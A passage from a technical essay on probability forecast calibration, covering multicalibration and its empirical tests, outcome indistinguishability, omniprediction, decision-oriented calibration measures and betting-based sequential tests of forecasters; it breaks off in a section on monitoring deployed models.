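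The original algorithm looks for miscalibrated subsets by checking them one by one, and 20 yes-or-no attributes already give 77,520 subsets defined by the values of four attributes. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that finding a miscalibrated subset in a collection is as hard as weak agnostic learning, in which a learner must find a rule that predicts noisy labels somewhat better than chance whenever the collection contains a good one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time for some large collections must grow at least as fast as some power of the number of subsets. In practice, researchers search with a learning algorithm such as decision trees, which may miss some miscalibrated subsets.

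### When questions arrive one at a time

Many forecasters must answer each question before they see the next, and can learn only from earlier outcomes. To measure their calibration error, researchers add up forecast minus outcome separately for each forecast value, then take the absolute values of these sums and add them together. With T questions, the best known method for ordinary calibration keeps this error slightly below the order of T^(2/3), and no method can do better than about T^0.544. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that for multicalibration an error of order T^(2/3) is unavoidable in general, even with just three subsets that don't overlap, so multicalibration is strictly harder than calibration. Ignoring constants, an error of that order averages about 0.1 per question after 1,000 questions and 0.01 after a million.

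The figure of T^(2/3) comes from balancing rounding error against chance error. Suppose a forecaster knows every real probability and rounds it to one of m values. Over T questions, rounding adds an error of at most about T/m. Each value is used about T/m times, so chance shifts its total by about √(T/m), which adds up to about √(mT) over all m values. The two errors are equal, at about T^(2/3), when m is T^(1/3). With 1,000 questions, that means ten values and an error of about 100 from each source.

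In ordinary calibration, a forecaster can sometimes score better by being dishonest. If too many of its 60% events have happened, it can give 60% to an event it considers less likely, so that the new error offsets the old one. The proof blocks this by sorting questions into three subsets, according to whether the forecast is well above the real probability, well below it or close to it. Dishonest forecasts fall into the first two subsets, and within each they all err in the same direction, so their errors can't cancel. The chance errors of honest forecasts accumulate in the third. The proof needs no adversary, because the events are independent and the forecaster can see each event's probability in the question.

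These three subsets depend on the forecast itself. Calibration is easier on subsets that depend only on the question, such as its topic or deadline, as long as the number of subsets is fixed. The forecaster can then run a separate copy of an ordinary calibration method for each combination of subsets a question can belong to, although ten subsets may require 1,024 copies. If the number of subsets grows with T, even very slowly, the harder bound applies again.

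### Whether correction improves well-trained models

Every correction lowers the Brier score, so a model trained thoroughly to minimise squared error may need few further corrections. Theorists have proved versions of this for large neural networks, but as Globus-Harris and Livni Navon note, the results don't specify which subsets a given network will be calibrated on.

Hansen, Devic and colleagues examined this question in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* (2024). They ran correction algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets, with 10 to 20 subsets in each. The data for the corrections came out of the training data, so each corrected model was compared with one trained on all the data. They also tried isotonic regression, an older method that fits a single rising curve from forecasts to observed frequencies without using the subsets. The table gives the calibration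 error on the worst subset for four of their models.

| Model and data | No correction | 2018 algorithm | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network, medical survey | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.089 |
| Naive Bayes, medical survey | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.122 |
| DistilBERT, online comments | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-56, Amazon reviews | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.078 |

For simple neural networks on tabular data, correction did not significantly improve calibration on the worst subset. It helped badly calibrated models a great deal, but isotonic regression often helped them nearly as much, presumably because such models make similar errors in every subset. On images and text, the 2018 algorithm reduced calibration error on the worst subset in five of six experiments, in one case from 0.07 to 0.02. Setting aside data for correction could reduce accuracy, by about 2% in one example.

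Because Hansen and colleagues had found so little effect on tabular data, *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) tested a correction method on photographs of faces and skin lesions as well as census data. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) found correction especially useful for models trained on weak labels, which give only indirect information about the right answers, because these models started out less well calibrated.

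*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest deployment, a system at Meta that corrects hundreds of models and makes over a million predictions per second. The system trains decision trees on the features of each case and the model's current forecast, adjusts the forecast, and repeats until performance on held-out data stops improving. Because the trees can split on both the features and the forecast, they can find a miscalibrated range of forecasts within a subset that no one has named. With 1,000 subsets, a prediction takes about 20 microseconds, compared with about 5,000 for the 2018 algorithm.

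Tax and colleagues ran live trials on 27 models that already used Platt scaling, which adjusts all forecasts with one two-parameter formula. MCGrad significantly outperformed Platt scaling on 24. The Brier score of one model fell from 0.0394 to 0.0365, though two others improved by less than 2%. In offline tests on another 120 models, the logarithmic score improved for 88.7% and overall calibration for 86%. The median improvement in the logarithmic score was 1.4%, while the median calibration error fell by 54%. For the worst-affected tenth of models, calibration error rose by 7.6% or more. The team examined a sample of the failures and traced most of them to mistakes in setting up the data, such as training and testing on different populations.

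I think these results conflict with Hansen and colleagues' findings less sharply than Tax and colleagues suggest. On public data, starting from logistic regression, MCGrad reduced error by only 2.8% on the medical survey of 11,000 people, but by 93% on a census dataset of 3.2 million. Hansen and colleagues' tables had at most about 200,000 rows. For its live models, Meta reported overall performance and overall calibration but not error within subsets, so those results are good evidence that the method is useful but only indirect evidence that the models are multicalibrated.

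For language models, the obvious application is to the confidence they attach to their answers. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) give the example of a score that is calibrated overall but too low for questions about state capitals and too high for academic citations. They tested four small models of the time on six sets of questions. Because questions don't come already divided into subsets, the researchers either grouped those with similar text or had a model label each one by answering yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it involved mathematics.

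The original algorithm tended to overfit. On one set of questions it lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.259, but a simple two-parameter adjustment reached 0.246. Detommaso and colleagues therefore made the bands larger and stopped correcting once held-out performance no longer improved, which lowered the score to 0.242. Their method was also better calibrated than the simple adjustment on all 16 subjects they measured, usually by a small margin. In law, it cut the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from about 36 points to 9, while the simple adjustment cut it to 10. On four subjects, including religion and political science, ordinary calibration with separate bands but no subsets did better still. The questions had known answers, so the results may not carry over to forecasts of future events.

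### Subsets nobody named

Multicalibration does not guarantee calibration on subsets outside the collection. Tax and colleagues' tests on 11 public datasets show how much this can matter. They first measured the error on fewer than 15 named subsets per dataset, then on many more generated by combining the features. The 2018 algorithm and the method from *Discretization-free Multicalibration* received the named subsets, while MCGrad received only the features.

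| Method | Average reduction in error, named subsets | Average reduction in error, generated subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | 16% | 9.6% |
| 2018 algorithm | 36% | 1.4% |
| Discretization-free method | 51% | 11.9% |
| MCGrad | 54% | 56.1% |

The 2018 algorithm achieved almost nothing beyond the subsets it was given. Using features instead helps, and it spares engineers from having to name subsets, which many at Meta found difficult, but the trees can still split only on recorded features. If nobody had recorded the deadlines of the topic A questions, the forecaster would have kept forecasting 90% on all 500.

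Checking calibration on overlapping subsets leaves a less obvious gap. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 70% on each of 400 questions. Half are about trade and half about defence, and each half is split evenly between large and small countries.

| | Large countries | Small countries | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 90 of 100 happen | 50 of 100 happen | 70% |
| Defence | 50 of 100 happen | 90 of 100 happen | 70% |
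| Both | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The forecaster is perfectly calibrated on trade, defence, large countries and small countries, but wrong by 20 points on every combination of topic and size. A user with a question about trade and a small country needs the evaluator to have specified that combination and found enough resolved questions about it.

Hansen and colleagues point out that nearly any imperfect predictor is miscalibrated on some subset, such as the cases it gets wrong. Requiring calibration on every subset would therefore demand perfect foresight. The collection of subsets has to be limited, and whoever chooses it decides which users the guarantee covers.

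For those users, the guarantee still holds after some changes in the questions. The forecaster that gave 70% to everything lost its calibration when the mix of topics changed. After the first two corrections, it would remain calibrated under any mix of the two topics, as long as events still happen 90% of the time on A and 50% on B. If the rate on topic A changes, the old corrections may make the forecasts worse, and Tax and colleagues warn that checking against held-out past data may not prevent this.

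## Outcome indistinguishability, or forecasts tested as models of reality

A forecast of 70% can be used to simulate an outcome by tossing a coin weighted to land "yes" 70% of the time. Doing this for every forecast produces a list of simulated outcomes to compare with the real ones. If the forecasts are good, the two lists should look alike. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) built a standard on this idea in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, which appeared at a conference in 2021. Multiaccuracy and multicalibration are versions of this standard, and stricter versions apply when an evaluator can question the forecaster or read its code.

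### The test

A distinguisher is a test that takes a question and an outcome and returns 1 or 0. Write x for the question, y for its real outcome and ỹ for the simulated one, which is 1 with probability P. The forecasts are outcome indistinguishable, for a named class of distinguishers and a tolerance ε, when

|Pr[A(x, y) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ỹ) = 1]| ≤ ε, for every distinguisher A in the class.

Both probabilities refer to a question drawn at random. The forecasts pass the test if the distinguisher returns 1 about equally often on real and simulated outcomes, however often that is.

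One distinguisher returns 1 when the question is on topic A and the event happened. In reality, 450 of the 1,000 questions meet both conditions, so it returns 1 with probability 0.45. In the simulation for the forecaster that gives every question 70%, each of the 500 topic A events happens with probability 0.7, so the distinguisher returns 1 with probability 0.35. The table also shows some other distinguishers and the forecaster that is right on each topic.

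| Forecasts | Distinguisher returns 1 if | Real outcomes | Simulated outcomes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on everything | The event happened | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 70% on everything | Topic A, and the event happened | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 70% on everything | Topic B, and the event happened | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 90% on A, 50% on B | Topic A, and the event happened | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 90% on A, 50% on B | Topic A with a distant deadline, and the event happened | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

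Dividing a gap by the subset's share of the questions gives the error of the average forecast on that subset. For topic A, this is 0.10/0.5, or 20 percentage points. In the last row it is 0.03/0.1, or 30 points, yet the forecaster would pass at a tolerance of 0.05 because the gap itself is only 0.03. It could also pass under the share-weighted definition of multicalibration.

A gap of 0.10 is also hard to notice in a single case. Someone who receives one outcome, equally likely to be real or simulated, and guesses "real" whenever the topic A distinguisher returns 1 will be right only 55% of the time. With all 1,000 outcomes, the difference between 450 and 350 is obvious. Dwork and colleagues prove that, for suitable classes of distinguishers, the gap on a batch of m independent cases is at most m times the largest gap on one case. A guarantee for batches of 1,000 may therefore need a far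 smaller tolerance on each case.

### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits a program that estimates patients' chances of surviving five years. The board receives patients' files with either real or simulated outcomes, and its power depends on what else it may examine. In the table, s is the size of the distinguishers (measured as logic circuits), q is the number of queries each may make, and d is the number of bits describing a case. The sizes leave out constant factors, including those in the exponents.

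| Level | What the distinguisher may use | Corresponding standard | Size of forecaster that is sure to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | The case and the outcome | Multiaccuracy | s/ε² |
| Sample access | The forecast for that case as well | Multicalibration | s/ε² |
| Oracle access | Forecasts for any other cases it asks about | Stronger than multicalibration | s × q^(1/ε²) |
| Code access | The forecaster's full program | At least as strong as oracle access | d^(2^(1/ε²)) |

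The first correspondence follows from the example. For each subset S, the distinguisher "in S, and the event happened" measures the error of the average forecast on S. Conversely, any distinguisher without access to the forecasts defines two subsets: the cases where it would return 1 for a "yes" outcome, and those where it would return 1 for a "no" outcome. If the average forecast is right on both subsets, the distinguisher detects almost no gap.

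Multiaccuracy becomes multicalibration when distinguishers also receive the forecast as input. The earlier forecaster gives heads a probability of 100% on 50 coin tosses and 0% on another 50. Its average forecast is right, so the distinguisher "the coin landed heads" doesn't separate the real tosses from simulated ones. But a distinguisher that also receives the forecast can return 1 for "the forecast was 100% and the coin landed tails", which happens on about a quarter of the real tosses and never in the simulation.

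With oracle access, the board can get the program's forecast for a similar patient it has never seen. The extra power comes from choosing these queries after seeing the case. Dwork and colleagues show that the board gains nothing over sample access if it can query the program only beforehand and keep a limited set of notes, provided that the sample-access class includes a version of each distinguisher for every possible set of notes.

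To show how great that power can be, they use a problem about networks. Suppose the questions concern how many groups of ten people in a network all know one another, which is very slow to count directly. A distinguisher can instead ask the forecaster about groups of nine within each person's circle of acquaintances, add up the answers and divide by ten. It can check a hard answer cheaply, as long as the forecaster is right about the easier questions, and other distinguishers check those in the same way. A forecaster that passes them all must be able to solve the hardest problem, even though every distinguisher is fast. (The actual proof uses yes-or-no questions derived from the counts, and allows for some wrong answers.)

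Building such a forecaster takes correspondingly more computation. A correction algorithm like the one for multicalibration works at every level, but with oracle access each correction includes a distinguisher that makes q calls to the previous version of the forecaster, so the forecaster can grow q-fold with every round. At a tolerance of 0.1, and ignoring constants, a forecaster 100 times the size of the distinguishers is enough for sample access. For oracle access with ten queries per distinguisher, the bound is 10¹⁰⁰ times their size. This is an upper bound, but if counting these groups is as hard as computer scientists believe, no method can avoid a steep increase in general.

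Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores, such as those American courts use, should be able to query the algorithm and not just see its past predictions. They support this with a proof that queries can expose errors that equally fast tests on past predictions would miss. The proof relies on artificial cases, so it doesn't show how often this happens with real forecasters.

*Beyond Bernoulli* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that the same approach works for outcomes other than yes or no. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of forecasting rainfall in all 50 US states. A forecaster could be right on average about Massachusetts and about Rhode Island but miss that a storm in one usually hits the other. A distinguisher that multiplies the two states' rainfall would detect this error.

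### One forecaster for many users

People who use forecasts to make decisions need some assurance that they won't regret relying on them. Omniprediction offers this to many users at once. An evaluator names a family of loss functions, one for each kind of user, and a collection of benchmark rules for making decisions without the forecasts. A forecaster is an omnipredictor if every user who takes its forecasts at face value does almost as well as with the best benchmark rule:

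average of ℓ(y, best action given P) ≤ average of ℓ(y, c(x)) + ε,

for every loss function ℓ in the family and every rule c in the collection. The best rule may be different for each user, but the forecasts are the same for all.

The managers from the first section show how a calibrated forecaster can fail. At a forecast of 70%, they all pay 20 for the backup plan that saves 100. The benchmark rule "pay only on topic B" costs 20 on topic B and an average of 10 on topic A, where 10% of the events fail to happen. Its average loss is 15, which is 5 less per question than the managers lose by following the forecaster.

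Loss outcome indistinguishability is a stricter standard. Its distinguishers measure how much more a user would lose by following a benchmark rule than by following the forecasts, and this difference must be about the same for real and simulated outcomes.

| Outcomes | Loss with the 70% forecasts | Loss with "pay only on topic B" | Advantage of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 20 | 25 | 5 |
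| Real | 20 | 15 | −5 |

In the simulation, the forecasts are the true probabilities, so no rule can beat a user who acts on them. If each benchmark rule's advantage over that user is about the same in reality, none can beat the user by much there. Loss outcome indistinguishability therefore implies omniprediction.

Earlier methods for building omnipredictors mostly relied on multicalibration, or on a weaker combination of overall calibration and multiaccuracy. In October 2026, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues showed in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* that an omnipredictor doesn't need to be calibrated or multiaccurate, and that even its average forecast can be wrong.

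In their simplest example, each question has several yes-or-no features, and the event happens exactly when an odd number of them are "yes". The benchmark rules can use only one feature each. A single feature gives no information about the outcome, so a forecaster that always gives 50% is an omnipredictor. A second forecaster gives 100% for the events that will happen and 50% for the rest. Each of its forecasts is at least as close to the truth as the first forecaster's, so no user can do worse with it, and it is also an omnipredictor. But its average forecast is 75%, although only half of the events happen. A bettor could sell contracts on every question it forecasts at 50% and win each time, because none of those events happen.

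The managers would be quite happy with this forecaster, since they would pay 20 on half the questions and nothing on the rest, for an average loss of 10. But they would misjudge the alternatives. The forecasts imply that never paying would cost them 25 per question, when it would actually cost 50. Omniprediction guarantees that the managers do well compared with the benchmarks, but not that they can accurately judge the margin from the forecasts.

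Loss outcome indistinguishability does guarantee this, and Casacuberta and colleagues show that it requires a form of both calibration and multiaccuracy. They assume the user has a neutral action, whose loss is the same whatever happens, and that the benchmarks include always taking it. Paying for the backup plan is such an action, since it costs 20 either way. Its loss is the same under real and simulated outcomes, so if the comparison with it is right to within α, the expected loss from the decisions based on the forecasts must be too, which is a form of calibration. Subtracting that loss from the other comparisons shows that the expected loss of every benchmark rule is right to within 2α, which is a form of multiaccuracy.

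These results suggest that the usual construction methods may require more than is necessary for someone who only needs good decisions. Someone who also uses the forecasts to budget for losses, or to decide whether the forecaster is worth paying for, has reason to ask for the stricter standard.

### Calibration measures aimed at decisions

A user who has only a list of past forecasts and outcomes can still ask how much harm it would do to take the forecasts at face value. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between each forecast and how often the events given that forecast happened. Gopalan and Hu (2025) show in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* that this error equals the largest difference any distinguisher could find between actual outcomes and outcomes drawn from the forecasts, if it sees only the forecast and the outcome.

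A tiny change in the forecasts can greatly change the expected calibration error. Suppose two kinds of question are equally common, and one always resolves "no" while the other always resolves "yes". A forecaster that gives 50% to both has an expected calibration error of zero. If it instead gives 49.9% to the first and 50.1% to the second, the error jumps to 0.499. Smooth calibration avoids this by allowing only distinguishers whose response changes gradually with the forecast, so the error stays tiny after the change.

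Calibration decision loss measures the cost to users directly. It is the most that any user, with payoffs between 0 and 1, could gain on average by reinterpreting the forecasts (reading 70% as 90%, for example) before acting on them. Two forecasters with the same expected calibration error can differ greatly on this measure:

- One forecaster gives 50% to events that happen 55% of the time. A user who earns 1 for guessing an outcome correctly might always guess "no" and be right 45% of the time, when guessing "yes" would be right 55% of the time. The loss is 0.10.
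- Another gives forecasts spread evenly between 5% and 100%, all of them 5 points too high. This changes a user's decision only when the threshold for acting lies between the real probability and the forecast, which is rare, and the mistake then costs little. The loss is at most 0.0026.

No finite number of questions is enough to estimate calibration decision loss in general, or even expected calibration error. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) therefore limits the reinterpretations that a user may consider. The number of questions needed then depends on how flexible the user's decisions can be, as measured by the VC dimension. This is the largest number of different forecasts for which the permitted reinterpretations could produce every pattern of acting and not acting.

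If a reinterpretation must keep the forecasts in the same order, a user who acts at 40% must also act at 60%. The VC dimension is then 1, and the loss is easy to estimate. If the reinterpretation must instead change gradually with the forecast, the VC dimension is infinite, because a curve with a gentle slope can cross a user's threshold any number of times by rising slightly above it and dipping slightly below. Each crossing reverses the decision, however small the change in the forecast. Estimation becomes possible again if the user's losses also change gradually with the forecast.

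Gopalan and colleagues distinguish this "no regrets" guarantee from a "no surprises" guarantee, under which users lose about as much as the forecasts led them to expect. Surprises are easier to check for than regrets, because comparing forecasts with outcomes over intervals of forecast values is enough. Gopalan and colleagues also prove that isotonic regression, the older correction method in Hansen and colleagues' experiments, produces a single corrected forecaster that is nearly as good for every user as the best order-preserving reinterpretation, given enough data.

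Forecasts are harder to test on questions with many possible outcomes, such as an election with ten candidates. One standard, decision calibration, requires expected and actual losses to match for every user with a limited number of actions, but the work needed to measure it grows exponentially with the number of outcomes, even if users have only two actions. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2025), in *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration*, start from a particular user's payoffs. They group questions by the payoff the user expects and compare it with the average payoff the user receives in each group. The test therefore needs only one number per question, however many outcomes there are. Forecasts that pass it don't always lead the user to the best decisions, but they let the user know when to expect a poor result.

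None of these measures would help the managers on topic A, because the forecaster that gives 70% to everything has a calibration decision loss of zero.

### What the probability of a single event means

Tomorrow happens only once, so it is unclear what a 70% chance of rain means. It could be the frequency of rain among similar days, but a detailed enough description makes every day unique. It could also be a real probability belonging to that day, but nobody ever observes such a probability. Outcomes alone can't even show whether real probabilities lie between 0 and 1 or everything is determined in advance. Dwork and colleagues recount that the statistician Philip Dawid examined nine conceptions of probability, proposed his own approach, and concluded that individual risk remained elusive.

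Outcome indistinguishability suggests treating a probability as a number that no available test can refute. In a strong statement of this view, Farina and Perdomo write that if no computation can distinguish real data from a model's data, "then this model effectively is the 'real' data generating process."

An obvious objection is that two forecasters can both pass the test while giving different probabilities for the same event. Gopalan and Hu note that one calibrated forecaster may give a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and another 30%, because each is calibrated over a different group of days. If passing the test were enough to make a forecast the probability of rain, there would be two probabilities of rain tomorrow.

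A defender can reply that the class of distinguishers was too small. Suppose we add the distinguisher "the first forecast is at least 30 points above the second, and it rained". On days when the forecasts differ by that much, each forecaster's average forecast must be close to the actual frequency of rain, so the two averages must be close to each other. With a tolerance of 0.01, the two forecasters can differ by at least 30 points in that direction on at most 0.02/0.3 of all days, or one in 15. Forecasters that pass a richer class of tests must therefore agree on most questions.

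But the forecasters may still disagree about tomorrow, and agreement wouldn't make them right. Suppose a code that nobody can break in a reasonable time fixes every outcome in advance, half as "yes" and half as "no". A forecast of 50% for every question would pass every practical test. Someone with the key would forecast each outcome perfectly, and it would be strange to say that this person was wrong about the probabilities or merely had different ones. Dwork and colleagues describe their result as showing that one can learn an incorrect model whose faults no efficient inspection would detect. They also point out that better data about each case can expose a forecaster that passed every test on the old data.

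The narrower claim still holds despite the objection. Someone limited to certain data and tests cannot show that a forecast is wrong if it is indistinguishable from reality under those limits. A single-case probability is therefore relative to a class of tests, so a forecaster's 70% has a definite meaning only once someone specifies which tests it passed.

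## Testing a forecaster by betting against it

An evaluator can let an imaginary bettor trade at the forecast probabilities instead of comparing real outcomes with simulated ones. If the bettor's capital grows many times larger, either the forecasts are wrong or the bettor was very lucky, and luck becomes less plausible the more the capital has grown. The evaluator can look at the result after every question and doesn't have to decide in advance how many outcomes to wait for. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) traces the idea to the statisticians Abraham Wald and Herbert Robbins.

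### The betting protocol

Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk, who rebuilt probability theory on betting games, describe the test as a game played in rounds. *Defensive forecasting* gives the version for yes-or-no events. The bettor starts with a capital of 1, and each round has four steps:

1. The details of the case, such as its topic, become known.
2. The forecaster announces a probability P.
3. The bettor buys s contracts at the price P, or sells them if s is negative.
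4. The outcome y becomes known, and the bettor's capital changes by s(y − P).

The bettor's capital must never fall below zero, so a bettor with capital K can buy at most K/P contracts or sell at most K/(1 − P). Derr and Williamson show that trading contracts is enough, because any other permitted bet on a yes-or-no event does no better than some number of contracts.

The bettor can choose its stake by starting from its own probability q. Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, use a bet that multiplies the capital by q/P if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − P) if it doesn't. Suppose the forecast is 70% and the bettor believes 90%. The bettor spends two thirds of its capital on contracts, and its capital then grows by a factor of 9/7 or shrinks to a third. If the forecast is right, the expected multiplier is

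P × q/P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)/(1 − P) = q + (1 − q) = 1.

Statisticians call such a multiplier an e-value. It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the forecasts are right. The product of the multipliers so far is the bettor's running capital, which is called a wealth process. The bettor is in effect a rival forecaster, and the logarithm of its capital is the amount by which its own probabilities would have beaten the forecaster's in total logarithmic score.

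### Ville's inequality

An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 turns the capital into a test. If the forecasts are right, then for any c above 1,

Pr(the capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c.

The chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting capital is therefore at most 1 in 20. Suppose the bettor starts with 1 and quits as soon as it has 20. Every bet is fair or worse, so its expected capital is at most 1 whenever it quits. If it had more than a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, its expected capital would be more than 1, because its capital is never negative.

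As a check, consider a bettor that stakes all its capital on each event at a price of 0.70. Each success multiplies its capital by 1/0.7, so a starting capital of 1 passes 20 after nine successes in a row. If the 70% forecasts are right, the chance of that is 0.7⁹, or about 4%.

The word "ever" means the evaluator can stop at any time, because the bettor's 5% false alarm rate covers the whole test, however long it runs. A conventional test at the 5% level has that false alarm rate only if the evaluator fixes the number of questions beforehand. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, warns that someone who runs a conventional test every day for a year will almost certainly get false alarms even if nothing is wrong.

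Ville's inequality requires only that the bettor place each bet before the outcome and that each forecast be the correct probability given what was known at the time of the bet. The events don't need to be independent.

### How fast the capital grows

Suppose the forecaster gives 70% to every question on topic A, and the bettor knows that 90% of these events happen. The average growth of its log capital per question is

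0.9 × ln(9/7) + 0.1 × ln(1/3) ≈ 0.116.

The bettor's capital reaches 20 when its log reaches ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 26 questions on average. There is a 28% chance that the first 12 events all happen, in which case the bettor gets there after 12 questions. Each event that doesn't happen cancels the gains from four or five that do.

The reckless bettor's expected capital grows faster, at 29% per question, but the first failure wipes it out. To reach 20, the bettor needs nine successes in a row, which has a 39% chance. The stakes based on q = 90% instead maximise the average growth of log capital. Statisticians associate this rule with the engineer John Kelly.

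In practice, a bettor has to learn the 90% from the outcomes. One simple method is to set q to (events so far + ½)/(questions so far + 1). This bettor starts at 50%, on the wrong side of the forecast, and approaches 90% as the record grows. After 40 questions with 36 events, it has a capital of 13, while the bettor that knew the pattern has 105. The table shows how long each takes to reach a capital of 20 if events happen at exactly the true rate.

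| True rate when the forecast is 70% | Questions needed if the bettor knows the rate | Questions needed if it must learn the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 26 | 44 |
| 80% | 120 | 230 |
| 75% | 490 | 1,100 |
| 71% | 12,500 | 35,000 |

The bettor may also not know which questions to bet on. It can then divide its capital equally among 100 smaller bettors, each assigned to one subset of the questions. The test remains valid because an average of e-values is itself an e-value. To bring the total to 20 on its own, the bettor assigned to topic A has to multiply its share by 2,000. If it knows the rate, that takes about 40 more questions on topic A than multiplying its share by 20 would. As with multicalibration, the number of extra questions grows only with the logarithm of the number of subsets.

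Henzi and colleagues used simulations with 1,024 to 8,192 forecasts to measure how much harder it is for a bettor to find errors when it must learn from data how to bet. They compared their bettor with the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, a standard check in medicine that sorts forecasts into bins and compares expected with actual counts. A bettor that knew the true probabilities found errors about as often as the standard test. The practical version used half the data to estimate how often events occurred at each forecast probability, then bet on the other half. It found errors less often and needed more than about 2,000 forecasts to detect slight errors reliably.

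In return, the practical version almost never raised a false alarm (in at most 1% of runs, against a permitted 5%), and it gave the evaluator less room to choose the answer. Henzi and colleagues applied both tests to forecasts of credit card defaults in Taiwan in 2005, using 6,000 cardholders for validation. For a standard statistical model, the bettor's capital reached 7 × 10²⁸, and the Hosmer-Lemeshow test also clearly rejected the model. After the forecasts were corrected with isotonic regression, the capital was only 20.04. The Hosmer-Lemeshow p-value then ranged from essentially 0 to 0.91 across 80 reasonable ways of choosing the bins, so a researcher could have reached almost any verdict by choosing among them.

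### A single rare event

The bettor gets long odds on rare events. The forecaster in the earlier example gives one in a million to events whose real probability is one in a thousand. A bettor that sets q to one in a thousand loses about 0.1% of its capital each time the event doesn't happen. When the event does happen, the capital grows by a factor of 0.001/0.000001, or 1,000.

The bettor usually has enough capital to wait for an event. After 1,000 questions without one, it still has 37% of its starting capital, so an event on the next question would bring it to about 370 times the starting amount. It passes 20 times the starting amount if the first event comes within about 3,900 questions, which has a 98% chance. If the forecast of one in a million were right, the chance of any event in that time would be only 0.4%.

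The average growth in log capital is 0.0059 per question, the same as the expected logarithmic penalty for this forecast. But the capital shrinks until the first event, which comes after 1,000 questions on average. Dividing ln 20 by the average growth rate gives a wait of about 500 questions, which is unreliable because it assumes steady growth.

The bettor also has to be roughly right about the size of the error. If q is one in 100,000, the event multiplies the capital only tenfold. If q is 10%, the event multiplies it 100,000-fold, but the bettor loses a tenth of its remaining capital each time the event doesn't happen. It then reaches 20 only if the event comes within the first 81 questions, which has an 8% chance. An unsure bettor can divide its capital among five guesses for q, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. An early event would still multiply its total capital by at least 200.

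### Sequential tests of calibration

*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) introduced the first tests of this kind designed for calibration. It considers forecasts that assign probabilities across the whole range of values a quantity such as temperature could take. After each outcome, the evaluator records its percentile in the forecast. These percentiles are spread evenly if the forecasts are calibrated, but bunch near the top if the weather keeps turning out warmer than forecast.

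The bettor fits a curve to the earlier percentiles and multiplies its capital by the height of the curve at the next percentile. The area under the curve is always 1, so the expected multiplier is 1 if the percentiles are spread evenly. The curve can rise above 1 where percentiles have bunched, but must fall below 1 elsewhere.

In simulations with 360 forecasts, the bettor was about as good at finding errors as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, a conventional check of whether numbers are evenly spread. The bettor was better at detecting forecasts that were too wide or too narrow and worse at detecting bias. This comparison counted the bettor as successful if its capital reached 20 at any point. When judged only by its final capital, it did worse than the conventional tests.

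Arnold and colleagues then examined about five years of forecasts for 22 German weather stations. Over the whole period, the percentiles of the one-day wind forecasts at Schwerin looked evenly spread, and the bettor ended with almost nothing, although its capital had been above 10 million at the end of 2011. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the bias changed direction after that, and the bettor, which had learned the old bias, lost its winnings. A fall in capital therefore doesn't show that a forecaster has improved. The evaluator can still reject the forecasts, because Ville's inequality covers the highest capital reached.

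### Bets that use features of the case

A bettor that sees only past forecasts and outcomes, as in those tests, can't profit from the forecaster that gives 70% to both topics. *Bet on Features* (Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues, 2026) proves the general result: if the forecasts are calibrated given what the bettor can see, the bettor's expected log capital is never above zero, however badly the forecaster does on features the bettor can't see.

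One study examined forecasts for shops, such as a stock level that should cover demand on 70% of days. This amounts to a 70% forecast that demand will not exceed the stock, so the betting protocol applies directly. The bettor sees features of each day, such as whether there is a promotion, and learns from the outcomes so far how much to stake on each feature.

The researchers first checked for false alarms by betting against correct forecasts for 1,000 simulated products over 1,460 days. The share of bettors that reached 20 stayed close to the permitted 5%. They then tested Chronos-2, a widely used AI model for forecasting time series, on sales from 1,115 Rossmann stores. At middle levels such as 70%, a bettor without access to the features rarely reached 20. Bettors that knew about promotions or Saturdays reached it far more often, which also showed where the model was wrong. Giving a bettor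 more features didn't always help, because one that knew only the most useful feature could learn faster.

Antonov and colleagues also prove that a bettor with a lasting advantage will eventually reach 20, and they give an upper limit on the average wait. That limit is too loose for planning a test. For the 20-point error on topic A, it is about 5,600 questions even for a bettor that already knows the pattern, when such a bettor needs only about 26.

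### Monitoring a deployed model

A company that already uses a forecaster may care more about whether the forecaster's calibration has changed than whether it was ever perfect. Farran's method, PITMonitor, ranks each new percentile among all the earlier ones. As long as nothing changes, every rank is equally likely, even if the forecasts have always been biased. The bettor bets that some ranks will come up more often than others.

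Since the date of a possible change is unknown, the method divides the capital among bettors that start at different times. The bettor that starts at question τ gets a share of 1/(τ(τ + 1)), and these shares add up to 1. Later starters get smaller shares, so they need larger gains to raise the total. The bettor that starts at question 1,000 would have to multiply its share by about 20 million to bring the total to 20 by itself.

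Farran tested the method on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after it. The method raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in the other 96.2%. The table compares its average delay with that of ADWIN, the best of seven existing detectors.

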